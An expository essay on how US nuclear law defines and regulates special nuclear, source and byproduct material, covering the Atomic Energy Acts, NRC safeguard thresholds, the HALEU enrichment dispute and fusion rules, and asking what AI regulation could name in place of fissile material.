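# Materials-Based Definitions in Nuclear Law, and What AI Has in Place of Fissile Material

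## Fission, enrichment and the two Atomic Energy Acts

American law controls nuclear technology mostly by naming materials. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, lists plutonium, enriched uranium, and the raw materials uranium and thorium. Almost all its other rules depend on that list, including those on ownership, licensing, exports, patents and secrecy. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Energy Act and Related Legislation*, an official summary, describes the purpose of the whole statute, without mentioning bombs, as the proper management of three classes of material.

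One explanation for why these controls have worked as law is that their central terms name things people can weigh and assay (test for composition). An inspector with the right instruments can determine whether a drum holds plutonium, and the drum's owner can run the same test and get the same answer. Such a rule is administrable, meaning that officials and the people it binds can apply it consistently, mostly by measurement. If this explanation is right, anyone who wants to regulate AI along nuclear lines needs a counterpart to plutonium. The usual candidates are specialised chips, large training runs, the files that hold trained models, and research findings, and some are much easier to measure than others.

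The materials may not fully explain why the legal definition worked. For eighteen years the federal government owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and very few organisations anywhere could make either. With so few holders, and all of the material in government ownership, a much vaguer definition might have worked just as well. The claim to test is therefore only that the materials were *part* of the reason.

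### The physics the law relies on

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, versions of the same element that differ in weight. More than 99% of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7% is uranium-235. When a slow neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus usually splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. If on average at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. Uranium-238 usually absorbs slow neutrons without splitting. Physicists call a material fissile if it can sustain a chain reaction with slow neutrons, and the three important ones are uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium-239.

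Some neutrons always escape through the surface of a piece of fissile material. A small piece loses too many to sustain a chain reaction, while a larger piece has less surface for its volume and loses a smaller share. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain the reaction. It varies with the material and its surroundings, so no single figure applies to all cases. But because a chain reaction requires a minimum amount, a law has a physical reason to treat a gram of plutonium differently from a truckload.

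No quantity of natural uranium will produce a nuclear explosion, because its share of uranium-235 is too low. A few types of reactor run on natural uranium, but most power reactors need fuel with a few per cent of uranium-235, and weapons need a far higher share. Raising the share is called enrichment. It is hard because uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by a difference in weight of little more than 1%. Each pass raises the share only slightly, and the plant must repeat the process many times.

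Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but uranium-238 in a running reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 within days. Because plutonium is a different element, operators can separate it from the uranium with ordinary chemistry, though the spent fuel is so radioactive that they have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding. Thorium in a reactor turns into uranium-233 in much the same way, which is why the statute mentions thorium.

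Whether a bomb uses uranium-235 or plutonium, the material is the expensive part. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, spent most of its money on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made these materials, and only a small share on the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs. Controlling the material is therefore most of what a government needs to do to stop others from building simple fission weapons, even if the ideas become known. Thermonuclear weapons needed years of further design work, so knowledge is a bigger part of the barrier to building them.

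### 1946: the government owns everything

The U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* a year after Hiroshima, with little idea of where the technology was going. It conceded in the act's findings that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that any law on the subject would need revising. But it could specify the materials involved, and it defined "fissionable material" as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, anything else that a new five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction, and anything artificially enriched with these. It put raw uranium and thorium in a separate class called source material.

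The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country, existing or future. Scientists could get permission to keep some in a laboratory but could not own it. The Commission also owned the plants that made the material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It was likewise barred from giving any research applicant an amount "sufficient to construct a bomb or other military weapon".

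These two provisions are good evidence for the materials thesis, because Congress took a threshold that exists in nature and wrote it into law. Applying them still required judgment. The Act contains no figure in kilograms, and both whether a research plant was too small and what counted as a reasonable time depended on "the opinion of the Commission". The Commission could measure how much plutonium a laboratory held, but it had to decide how much was too much.

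Control of source material began once ore had left its place of deposit in nature. After that, nobody could transfer it without a licence unless the Commission thought the quantity unimportant. Congress wanted uranium found, so it also told the Commission not to demand reports that would discourage prospecting.

Walker and Wellock (2010), historians of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, call the result "a virtual Government monopoly" in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* and write that the law did not allow private commercial use. On paper, the Atomic Energy Commission could license a civilian use ninety days after reporting to Congress that it had become practical. But the 1946 Act ruled out any such licence where the activity would also produce fissionable material, except in research or in the Commission's own programme. Every reactor that runs on natural or lightly enriched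 uranium makes plutonium, which the Act defined as fissionable material. That definition was enough to shut private companies out of the obvious way to build a power station, although the clause never mentions power stations.

### 1954: private reactors, government fuel

Eight years later Congress changed its mind. Walker and Wellock attribute this mainly to concern about prestige rather than energy supply, since officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would get to civilian nuclear power first. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". At congressional hearings that year, companies also complained that they could make no progress while the 1946 rules kept the technical data from them.

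The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private firms build, own and run reactors under licence. It renamed fissionable material "special nuclear material" and added uranium-233 to the named substances. The United States kept title to all of this material, so power companies in effect borrowed their fuel. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) set up a programme to get demonstration reactors built, and one inducement was a seven-year waiver of the charge for borrowing fuel. By August 1955, as Walker and Wellock recount, five companies or consortiums had announced plans for plants, which pleased and rather surprised the AEC.

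The 1946 rule capped the amount of material that any applicant could obtain at less than a bomb's worth. The 1954 Act replaced this cap with a ban on a use, requiring the Commission to distribute material on terms "such that no user will be permitted to construct an atomic weapon". The likely reason is that a cap practical for a laboratory would not work for a commercial power station, whose fuel contains a great deal of uranium-235, however dilute. When licensing users to hold the material, the Commission also had to consider its intended use as well as its physical characteristics and quantity, both of which a laboratory can measure.

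The material definitions established who needed a licence but not when the AEC should grant one. They were little help in judging whether a given reactor was safe, a question that took up a great deal of the agency's time. According to Walker and Wellock, the technology was too young for universal engineering standards, so the agency judged applications case by case. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired its panel of outside safety experts, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". A large part of nuclear regulation has therefore always depended on judgment rather than on measuring materials.

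The AEC made weapons and also promoted the industry it regulated. In 1974 Congress split it up, giving its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the rest to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy (DOE). The Atomic Energy Act still defines "Commission" as the AEC, so readers have to work out each time which successor the word refers to.

### How the other rules lean on the list

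Most of the 1954 Act's operative provisions depend on the definition of special nuclear material. The table lists the main ones as Congress enacted them.

| Rule | What it turns on |
|---|---|
| Possession | Nobody may hold or transfer special nuclear material without the Commission's authority |
| Production facility | Equipment that can make special nuclear material in amounts that matter for defence, or in a way that affects public health |
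| Utilization facility (in practice, a reactor) | Equipment that can use special nuclear material on the same two tests, or that is peculiarly adapted to using atomic energy on them |
| Facility licence | Anyone who makes, owns, imports or exports either kind of facility needs one |
| Export | Special nuclear material goes abroad only under an agreement in which the other country guarantees that it will not use it for weapons |
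| Byproduct material | Whatever becomes radioactive through the making or use of special nuclear material |
| Patents | No patent for an invention useful solely in using special nuclear material or atomic energy in a weapon |
| Restricted Data | All data on weapons, on producing special nuclear material, or on using it to make energy |

The definitions further down depend less closely on the material term. The facility definitions keep most of its precision because a reactor is a large object with measurable fuel inside it, though the Commission still has to decide by rule what amount "matters". Inventions are harder to classify because someone has to judge what they are useful for. Restricted Data is harder still, because no instrument can test whether a paragraph concerns the production of plutonium the way a chemist can test whether a sample is plutonium. The statute defines an atomic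 weapon by whether a device's principal purpose is to be a weapon or to help develop one, without using the material list.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, as amended to July 2024, defines special nuclear material as it did seventy years earlier, apart from a typing error. This shows only that the U.S. Congress left the definition alone. It doesn't prove that the definition works, because the definition of Restricted Data has also stayed the same and has caused far more trouble.

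A better test came in 1964, when Congress ended government ownership. The U.S. Code's *Development and Control of Atomic Energy* (2014) records that the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act repealed the section that vested title in the United States and amended more than a dozen others, but not the section of definitions. Under another provision of the 1964 Act, which CustomsMobile reprints among the notes to the Code, private ownership does not reduce the government's existing power to regulate the materials and the facilities. If the categories had depended entirely on government ownership, Congress would have had to rebuild them when it ended that ownership, but it evidently saw no need to.

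That counts against the ownership explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the government gave up title to the material but kept the plants that enriched uranium. The act that arranged the sale of its enrichment corporation is dated 1996 in the U.S. Code. For three decades after 1964, a utility could own its fuel and still depend on the government to enrich it. The small number of holders also remains a possible explanation, since private ownership did not bring many new producers.

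### Six questions

Anyone can put the same six questions to each of the nuclear categories, and to whatever an AI law might name in their place.

1. Can a test settle what the category covers? For plutonium it can. For "data concerning" plutonium, someone has to read and interpret.
2. Is there a scale of amount? A scale lets a law ignore trivial quantities and tighten as the danger grows, as Congress did with its bomb's-worth limit in 1946.
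3. Can outsiders detect the thing when its holder would rather they did not? A rule may be perfectly clear on paper and still depend on everyone's honesty.
4. How many people or organisations hold it? Ten licensees and ten million users need different laws, even if the definition is the same.
5. Who can move the boundary, and how? Technology changes faster than statutes, so somebody needs the power to add to a list, and the people on the wrong side of the line will want some check on that power.
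6. How closely does the category track the danger? Uranium enriched by a single percentage point counts as special nuclear material, although nobody could make a bomb of it without a great deal more enrichment. A category can pass every other test and still catch the wrong things, or miss the right ones.

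## Special nuclear material: a short list with a procedure for adding to it

The list of special nuclear material is short. The NRC's guide for the public, *Special Nuclear Material*, lists plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235. The definition also includes any other material that the Commission determines to be special nuclear material, but it excludes source material.

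The definition lists plutonium without specifying an isotope. Reactors produce several isotopes of plutonium, and some are better suited to weapons than others. Plutonium-238, for instance, gives off so much heat that NASA uses it to power spacecraft. Because the definition covers every isotope, a chemist who identifies the element has answered the legal question. The category therefore includes some plutonium that a bomb-maker would avoid.

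For uranium, the chemist also needs a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight to measure the share of each isotope. The definition covers uranium enriched to any level above the natural one, so power-station fuel at 4% uranium-235 and weapon material at 90% are both special nuclear material. It excludes source material, so natural uranium and ores, which have their own rules, do not fall into both classes.

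The Act also covers "any material artificially enriched by any of the foregoing", a phrase the NRC's guide leaves out. Some reactors burn a mixture of plutonium and ordinary uranium, and the phrase keeps the whole mixture in the category. The word "artificially" keeps out natural uranium, which always contains a little uranium-235.

The definition mentions neither amount nor purpose. A speck of plutonium in a university laboratory is special nuclear material whatever the university wants it for. Officials can tell whether the Act applies without knowing what anyone intends to do with the material. They still have to decide how strictly to control different amounts, which Congress left mostly to regulation.

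### Adding a material under section 51

Section 51 of the Act, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Determination of other material as special nuclear material*, lets the Commission add materials to the list. To add one, the Commission must find that the material is "capable of releasing substantial quantities of atomic energy". A laboratory can supply most of the evidence. The test is broader than it looks, because the 1954 Act defines atomic energy as energy from nuclear fission or nuclear transformation, and fusion is a nuclear transformation. Tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear weapons, could plausibly pass. The 1946 version of the test was narrower because it required the energy to come from a chain reaction.

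The Commission must also find that listing the material is in the interest of the common defence and security. This can't be measured with an instrument, and the requirement allows the Commission to leave a material off the list even if it clearly releases a great deal of energy.

The President must then expressly assent in writing. The Commission next sends its determination and the President's assent to the energy committees of Congress, and thirty days must pass while Congress is in session. Days during long adjournments don't count, so the wait can last well over a calendar month, although the committees may waive some or all of it. Congress doesn't have to approve the listing, but the wait gives it time to pass a law against the listing if members object.

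In 1946 the Commission could extend the list on its energy finding alone. Congress probably made the procedure much stricter in 1954 because of property rights. It was reasonable to require the President's signature, because the government still owned all special nuclear material and adding a substance to the list would have transferred any privately held supply of it to the United States. The 1954 Act promised compensation to anyone who lost material this way.

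Nobody seems to have used the procedure. The NRC states in its guide that it has not declared any other material to be special nuclear material. It last reviewed the page in July 2023, and a January 2026 copy has the same sentence. Strictly, the statement covers only the years since 1975, when the NRC took over from the AEC, but the guide doesn't list any earlier additions either.

Section 51 allows the Commission to add materials to the list but not to remove them, so plutonium stays on it however harmless a particular batch may be. Under a separate section, the Commission can exempt certain kinds, amounts or uses of material from the need for a licence.

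An unused procedure is weak evidence about how well the list works. Congress may have named everything that mattered, since few isotopes last long enough and build up in large enough amounts to be worth listing. Or the procedure may take so much political effort that officials find other ways to deal with a new material. The case of neptunium offers a way to distinguish between these explanations.

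### Neptunium and americium

Neptunium-237, which builds up in reactor fuel, and americium-241, which forms as plutonium ages, are not on the list of special nuclear material. Neither is fissile, but both can sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons, which is what matters in a weapon. It would be hard to deny that they can release substantial atomic energy, so the energy finding is no obstacle to listing them.

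The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has almost the same gap. Its founding statute names plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, and lets its Board of Governors add other materials. In 1999 the Board considered neptunium and americium and left both off. It judged that neptunium posed less danger than uranium or plutonium, and americium less still. It settled for voluntary arrangements under which states report on separated stocks and transfers, and inspectors at some plants check that operators handle neptunium as declared.

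DOE is stricter with its own stocks. Its order on nuclear material control puts separated neptunium-237 and americium in the same column as uranium-235 when it assigns levels of protection. A DOE site manager therefore has to treat a container of separated neptunium almost as if it were special nuclear material.

Officials instead used an internal department order for neptunium, which requires no presidential signature or thirty-day wait. A department can bind its own sites this way, and the government owns most of the country's separated neptunium, which it uses to make plutonium-238. Americium is harder to list because household smoke detectors contain it, in amounts of less than a millionth of a gram. Listing it as Congress listed plutonium would make millions of households holders of special nuclear material until the NRC wrote an exemption. The NRC already licenses americium as byproduct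 material, mainly for radiation safety.

This supports the rival explanation. At this edge of the list, control depends on who owns the material and very little on the statutory definition. If private firms began to separate neptunium in quantity, DOE's order would not apply to them, and someone would have to invoke section 51.

### How duties grow with the amount

The NRC's rules set thresholds in grams for the listed materials, although the definition itself does not. Reporting and record-keeping duties begin at one gram of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium, according to the accounting rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

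A higher threshold determines who does the licensing. The NRC lets states that have signed an agreement with it, called Agreement States, license small holders in its place, but only for amounts "not sufficient to form a critical mass". Taken literally, that phrase would require a physicist to assess every application, because a critical mass has no single value. The eCFR's *§ 150.11 Critical mass* sets fixed limits instead: 350 grams of uranium-235, 200 of uranium-233, or 200 of plutonium. For a mixture, the holder divides each amount by its own limit, and the sum of the results may not exceed one. A laboratory with enriched uranium containing 175 grams of uranium-235, plus 100 grams of plutonium, is exactly at the limit because it has half the permitted amount of each.

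The phrase, like the 1946 limit of a bomb's worth of material, gave no figure. When thousands of people have to follow such a phrase, officials pick numbers. These are cruder than the physics, but the holder and the inspector will agree on them.

The NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* sorts material into three categories, each with its own level of security duties, by its potential for use in a nuclear explosive, either directly or after further processing. The table gives the threshold for each category. For uranium, the thresholds count only the grams of uranium-235, not the weight of the whole batch.

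| Material | Category III (low significance) | Category II (moderate significance) | Category I (formula quantity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | More than 15 g | More than 1,000 g | 5,000 g |
| Uranium-233 or plutonium | 15 g | More than 500 g | 2,000 g |
| Uranium enriched to at least 10% but less than 20% | More than 1,000 g | 10,000 g | Never |
| Uranium enriched above natural but below 10% | 10,000 g | Never | Never |

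The materials in the top two rows have a name of their own, "strategic special nuclear material", and only they can reach Category I. Many sites hold a mixture, so the NRC combines them in a formula, which stands in FindLaw's January 2025 copy of its security definitions:

formula grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

A total of 5,000 grams or more is a "formula quantity" and puts the site in Category I. A 2026 copy of the accounting rules in eCFR has the same formula. The factor of 2.5 is the ratio of the two thresholds, 5,000 to 2,000 grams, so a site with plutonium alone reaches the limit at 2,000 grams. Category II has a similar formula with a factor of 2, because its thresholds are 1,000 and 500 grams.

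Suppose a site holds 3,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 900 grams of plutonium. Either stock alone would be in Category II. Together they make 3,000 + 2.5 × 900 = 5,250 formula grams, which is over the threshold, so the whole site needs Category I protection. A company might try to avoid this by moving some of the plutonium next door, so the NRC treats sites as one if it deems them close enough together. The category can therefore depend again on an official's judgment as well as on arithmetic.

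Security requirements differ by category. Guards at a Category I site train against a mock force of attackers. The general objectives for Categories II and III are more modest. Another FindLaw page lists them as minimising the chances of unauthorised removal, in proportion to the possible consequences, and helping to find missing material.

The NRC can change all of these duties and thresholds through ordinary rulemaking, which requires public comment but not the President's involvement. This is a more likely reason for the stability of the statutory list than foresight in 1954. Congress named the materials in the statute and left the parts most likely to need adjusting to the agency. For example, Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes* (2026) reports that the NRC proposed in 2026 to drop its own physical protection requirements for small holders in Agreement States and leave oversight of that material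 to the states. The proposal did not require a change to the definition of special nuclear material.

### The dispute over 20%

In the table, a small increase in enrichment can change the category sharply at 20%. Thirty kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75% contains 5,925 grams of uranium-235 and falls in Category III, the lowest. The same weight enriched to 20% contains 6,000 grams and falls in Category I, so an extra 75 grams of uranium-235 moves it up two categories. Uranium enriched to less than 20% adds nothing to the formula, however much of it a site has.

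For decades few people had a reason to care about the 20% line. Ordinary power stations use uranium enriched to below 5%, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. But many designs for small reactors need uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%, known in the industry as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Their developers have a strong incentive to get as close to 20% as they can without crossing it.

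Governments treat uranium enriched to 20% or more as directly usable in weapons, and by implication treat anything less as safe from such use. In June 2024, Kemp, Lyman and three colleagues argued in *Science* that the practical limit is lower than 20%, and that large-scale trade in high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) could therefore undermine the whole system of control. They proposed lowering the civilian limit to 10% or 12%.

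The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) publicised the finding and called for a security review across government agencies. Edwin Lyman, one of the five, is the organisation's director of nuclear power safety, so its support is not independent.

The strongest published objection is that an enrichment limit has to balance the risk of a weapon against the useful technology it rules out. Cosgrove and Read (2024) make this objection in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*. They argue that showing a weapon is conceivable at some enrichment isn't enough to decide where the limit should be, and they think a lower cap would do real damage to reactor development. They also found the article's argument unconvincing in several respects. The American Nuclear Society, a professional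 body, raised concerns about the article in its *Open letter to Science* (2024), but accepted that the proliferation risks need continual evaluation.

Both sides can agree on whether a batch of fuel is at 19.75% but disagree about whether the danger changes at that level. The public can't easily judge, because the best evidence concerns weapon design and much of it is secret. Cosgrove and Read seem right that physics alone can't set a legal limit. But their test requires an estimate of the risk, and the weapons laboratories employ the people best placed to make that estimate.

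Jill Hruby, who then ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, replied to the article in *Science* on 2 January 2025 (NNSA 2025). She wrote that the agency was finalising plans for a National Academies report on the proliferation risks of HALEU, and that such a study should consider the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel. Of these, only enrichment and quantity appear in the NRC's table. The Academies do not appear to have published a report by October 2026.

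The NRC had already taken a different approach in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule of 26 June 2026. The rule would keep the 20% line but require more of Category II sites, the category that covers large stocks of HALEU. The existing Category II requirements date from 1979. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered extra security at fuel plants in Categories I and III. It never wrote matching orders for Category II because the only licensed sites with that much material were research and test reactors, which it dealt with by letter.

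The proposal would require a Category II site to detect theft promptly, whereas the current standard is early detection. The site would also have to delay anyone trying to carry off material in bulk, and plan for its specific conditions. The NRC could add or remove measures according to each facility's risk. Existing holders with NRC-approved security plans could continue as they are.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticises most of the rule, which would also relax security at power stations, but calls the HALEU provision a "bright spot". The organisation reads the provision as recognition that the material is more dangerous than people had assumed. That reading is generous, because the NRC's discussion of Category II cites studies made after 2001, a gap in its rules and the needs of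 new applicants, but not the *Science* article. The NRC does say that protection should match how attractive the material is to a thief, which is at least compatible with what Kemp and colleagues argued.

If the rule becomes final, requirements will still jump at 10,000 grams of uranium-235 in HALEU, but by less. The 30 kilograms in the example above would still be in Category III. The rules would become somewhat less precise, because although weighing and assay would still determine a site's category, what the site must then do would depend more on the Commission's view of it.

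The rule was probably not final in early October 2026. Comments closed on 27 July. According to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the executive order behind the rule, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires final rules within eighteen months, so the deadline is late November. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency described a different rule, about reusing test data, as its first major change to reactor regulations since the order.

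### Ownership and the small number of holders

This record may owe as much to government ownership of all special nuclear material until 1964 as to the definition. An owner has methods of control that a regulator lacks. The AEC and its contractors had made nearly all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, so they knew who had borrowed it. They could attach conditions to the loan, charge for losses and ask for the material back. They could also usually check their own records to see whether a particular drum counted as special nuclear material.

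The dates fit this account. In December 1973, nine years after Congress allowed private ownership, the AEC issued the body of security rules that now contains the formula quantity. The Category II requirements followed in 1979. The government did without the detailed scale while it held title. Once it gave up title, officials needed another way to decide who must guard what, and they built one from the material definitions already in the Act. But fear of terrorism was also growing in the early 1970s, and that alone could explain why the AEC tightened security when it did.

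After 1964 the same definition had to determine when private owners needed licences, records and guards, but the government could still rely on there being very few such owners. Only two American fuel companies have licences for Category I amounts. According to the NRC's guide, no commercial plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel has a licence to operate. The NRC also managed without a modern set of rules for Category II for more than twenty years after 2001, because hardly anyone was in that tier. With so few licensees, officials can make up for a gap in the rules by writing to each one.

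That may not last. In June 2026 the NRC also proposed simpler licensing for plants that reprocess used fuel, along with new requirements for advanced reactor fuels. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the country is rebuilding the front end of its fuel industry "at a pace not seen in decades". FedScoop reports that the White House budget plan for 2027 would cut nearly 200 of the agency's full-time staff. If many more firms hold plutonium or HALEU, and fewer officials are there to write to them, the NRC will have to rely on the gram thresholds more than it ever has.

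## Source and byproduct material: concentration limits and gaps

Ordinary rock contains about 3 grams of uranium and roughly 10 grams of thorium per tonne, so a law that covered everything containing either element would cover granite worktops and garden soil. Regulators therefore need a concentration cut-off for both. Congress could apply the term special nuclear material to any amount of plutonium because almost all plutonium comes out of reactors.

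The Act's definition of source material has two parts. One covers uranium, thorium and any other material that the Commission adds under section 61, through much the same steps it would use to add a special nuclear material. The other covers ores containing these materials in whatever concentration the Commission sets by regulation. The NRC sets that concentration at 0.05% by weight of uranium, thorium or the two together in section 40.4 of its regulations.

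The 0.05% limit is 500 grams per tonne of ore. Ore with 400 grams of uranium per tonne (0.04%) is not source material, but ore with 600 grams (0.06%) is. Ore with 300 grams of uranium and 300 grams of thorium per tonne also qualifies, because the limit applies to their combined weight. A miner and an inspector can send samples to different laboratories and expect the same answer, but because ore is uneven, a result near the limit may depend on where they took the sample.

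### Where control begins

Section 62 of the 1954 Act kept the 1946 rule that control starts only when ore is removed from the ground, so a landowner needs no licence for unmined ore, however rich it is.

The NRC can exempt unimportant quantities of source material, and it has used that power to start control at an even later stage. Section 40.13 of its regulations (eCFR, *Unimportant quantities of source material*) lets anyone hold or transfer unprocessed ore without a licence as long as they don't refine or process it. The miner who digs up the 0.06% ore therefore has source material but doesn't need an NRC licence, while the mill that extracts the uranium does. This suits the agency because there are far fewer mills than places to dig.

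The boundary is less obvious where miners leave the rock in place. Operators now produce much American uranium by pumping a solution into the ore through wells and bringing up the dissolved uranium. The NRC treats this as processing and licenses it.

Section 40.13 also applies the 0.05% limit to materials other than ore. Anyone may hold a mixture, compound, solution or alloy without a licence if less than 0.05% of its weight is source material. One exception is "Australian-obligated" uranium, which the United States holds subject to conditions in an agreement with Australia. Laboratory tests can't identify it because its atoms are the same as those of other uranium, so only the paperwork shows which conditions apply.

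### Plates, lenses and counterweights

Many exempt consumer goods contain far more than 0.05% source material. The glaze on tableware made before 27 August 2013 may be up to 20% source material. An optical lens may contain 10% thorium or uranium. Aircraft counterweights made of depleted uranium metal are exempt if the manufacturer has stamped them with the required warnings. Gas mantles and welding rods may contain any amount of thorium.

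For these goods the NRC considers the product and its use as well as the concentration. Its exemption for lenses leaves out contact lenses, spectacles and the eyepieces of binoculars, presumably because people use these close to their eyes. None of the product exemptions covers manufacturing, so a factory making the glaze for orange dinner plates would need a licence, even though the owner of an old plate does not.

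When the owners are exempt, the agency loses track of the material. The NRC's final rule *Distribution of Source Material to Exempt Persons and to General Licensees* introduced a specific licence requirement for whoever first distributes such goods. Distributors must also report to the NRC so that it has timely information on the types and quantities in circulation.

A middle tier lies between exempt goods and full licensing. According to eCFR's *Small quantities of source material*, businesses, universities, hospitals and government agencies can hold up to 1.5 kilograms of uranium and thorium in forms such as powder or gas under a general licence, which requires no individual application.

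This is some evidence against the idea that material definitions work only when the government owns the material. Private firms held source material even under the 1946 Act, and many people now own some. But the definition has been workable partly because the NRC exempts most of them. The government also had another kind of leverage over the industry until the late 1960s, because the AEC was almost the only buyer of American uranium.

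### What a concentration limit misses

The 0.05% threshold is a round number that doesn't mark any physical change. The AEC probably chose it with the supply of bomb material in mind rather than radiation doses. It works quite well for that purpose, even though miners can profitably use ore below it. Rössing, a large and long-running uranium mine in Namibia, works ore that averages about 0.03%, which American rules would not class as source material. This gap is of little use to a would-be bomb-maker, because uranium has to be concentrated before it can be used in a weapon, and concentrating it raises it above 0.05%.

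The radiation dose, however, depends on how much material there is and how close people get to it. NRC's *Adequacy of 0.05 Weight Percent Limit in 10 CFR 40* acknowledges that material below the 0.05% limit could give members of the public hundreds of millirem a year, when the agency's own limit for public exposure is 100. NRC staff drafted a request for a new regulation in 1996 but never finished it. A licensee then asked to transfer dust from its industrial filters, containing less than 0.05% uranium and thorium, to somebody who needed no licence. Some cautious estimates put the resulting doses above the public limit.

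Staff first set out to stop such transfers by rule, but in November 2006 they concluded that existing policy was enough and closed the issue with no new requirements. The concentration limit therefore remains unchanged, despite a finding that it doesn't match the agency's own safety standard. The agency may have kept it because lowering it would have meant licensing many more holders of slightly radioactive industrial waste.

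A concentration limit also creates an incentive to dilute material. Suppose a plant has 100 tonnes of filter dust at 0.06%, containing 60 kilograms of uranium. If it mixes in 25 tonnes of clean sand, the same 60 kilograms make up 0.048% of the mixture, which is below the limit. The exemption's wording covers a mixture however it became dilute. The NRC could still object, since the plant would need a licence for the original dust and the agency can attach conditions to a licence. But anyone who later received the mixture would be exempt.

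### Byproduct material: a definition by origin

Byproduct material originally meant anything made radioactive by the production or use of special nuclear material, which in practice was mostly things that had been in or near a reactor. Under that definition, molybdenum-99, which hospitals use to prepare medical scans, was byproduct material if it came from a reactor but not if it came from a particle accelerator. A laboratory can identify an isotope from its radiation, but that doesn't establish where the isotope came from.

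The definition also excluded most waste from uranium mills. A mill removes most of the uranium from ore and leaves a sandy waste called tailings, which contains nearly all the radium and most of the radioactivity. Tailings usually fall below the 0.05% limit for source material, and they were not byproduct material because no reactor was involved. The NRC could control them through the mill's licence while the mill was running, but its authority was doubtful once the mill had closed. In 1978 Congress added tailings to the definition of byproduct material, provided that the ore was processed "primarily for its source material content". Similar waste from ore processed for rare earths is still excluded, so an official has to know what a plant was trying to extract in order to classify its waste.

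Doctors and watchmakers were using radium decades before the first reactor, and accelerators were producing isotopes for medicine and research by the 1930s. Both can be dangerous, but they lay outside federal licensing, and the states were left to control them. The Commission could add materials to the lists of source and special nuclear material, but not to the definition of byproduct material. Congress had to amend the Act to cover them, which it did on 8 August 2005, more than half a century after the definition first appeared.

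The 2005 amendment added "discrete" sources of radium-226 and material made radioactive in an accelerator, both only if produced for commercial, medical or research use. It also let the NRC add other natural radioactive materials that pose a threat similar to radium's, after consulting agencies including the Department of Homeland Security. Having to consult Homeland Security suggests Congress was worried about radiological ("dirty") bombs, which spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives, as well as accidents. The Department of Energy's summary of the Act still lists only reactor products and tailings.

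A discrete source is radioactive material that someone has deliberately concentrated for use. Radium that builds up as scale inside oilfield pipes doesn't qualify, however much there is, so the states remain responsible for it.

Congress wrote the first list around the materials and products of the bomb programme. Gaps appeared when regulators used that list to protect people from radiation in general. The list of special nuclear material has needed no additions because it is still used for its original purpose, preventing unauthorised bombs.

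The rules for byproduct material also depend on amounts, and the NRC has proposed changing how it sets them. The proposal, dated 5 October 2026, would replace the table of quantities that anyone may hold without a licence, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026). The new figures would come from an existing table that licensees use to determine which containers need a warning label. The NRC considers these figures better matched to risk because they are based on dose limits and assumptions about exposure. The source material changes described in the article concern training by government contractors and would not change the 0.05% limit.

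### Fusion machines

Fusion machines join light nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, instead of splitting heavy ones. Designs now under development need no uranium or plutonium, so a company could build a fusion power station without holding any source or special nuclear material. It would still have to manage radioactive material, because many designs use tritium as fuel and the neutrons from fusion make the surrounding structure radioactive.

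In 2009 the Commission claimed authority over any commercial fusion device that mattered for national defence or could affect public safety, but told its staff to wait until the technology was closer to market. NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), a proposed rule, reports that the staff offered three options in January 2023. The NRC could license fusion machines as utilization facilities, the class that contains fission reactors. It could instead license only their radioactive material under the byproduct rules. Or it could begin with the byproduct rules and later write criteria for moving some designs into the reactor class.

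The commissioners voted unanimously in April 2023 to regulate fusion machines under the byproduct material rules. POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes First Dedicated Regulatory Framework for Commercial Fusion Machines* reports that fusion developers had lobbied for this. The Act probably allowed the commissioners to choose either these rules or those for utilization facilities, because a utilization facility can be equipment adapted to using any kind of atomic energy, including fusion. Measuring the materials on site therefore could not have determined which rules applied.

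The commissioners' choice is easier to defend on the basis of the hazards. The fusion machines the NRC has in mind contain no fissile material and cannot sustain a fission chain reaction. If something goes wrong, the fusion stops by itself, and the structure doesn't need active cooling afterwards to keep its radioactive contents in.

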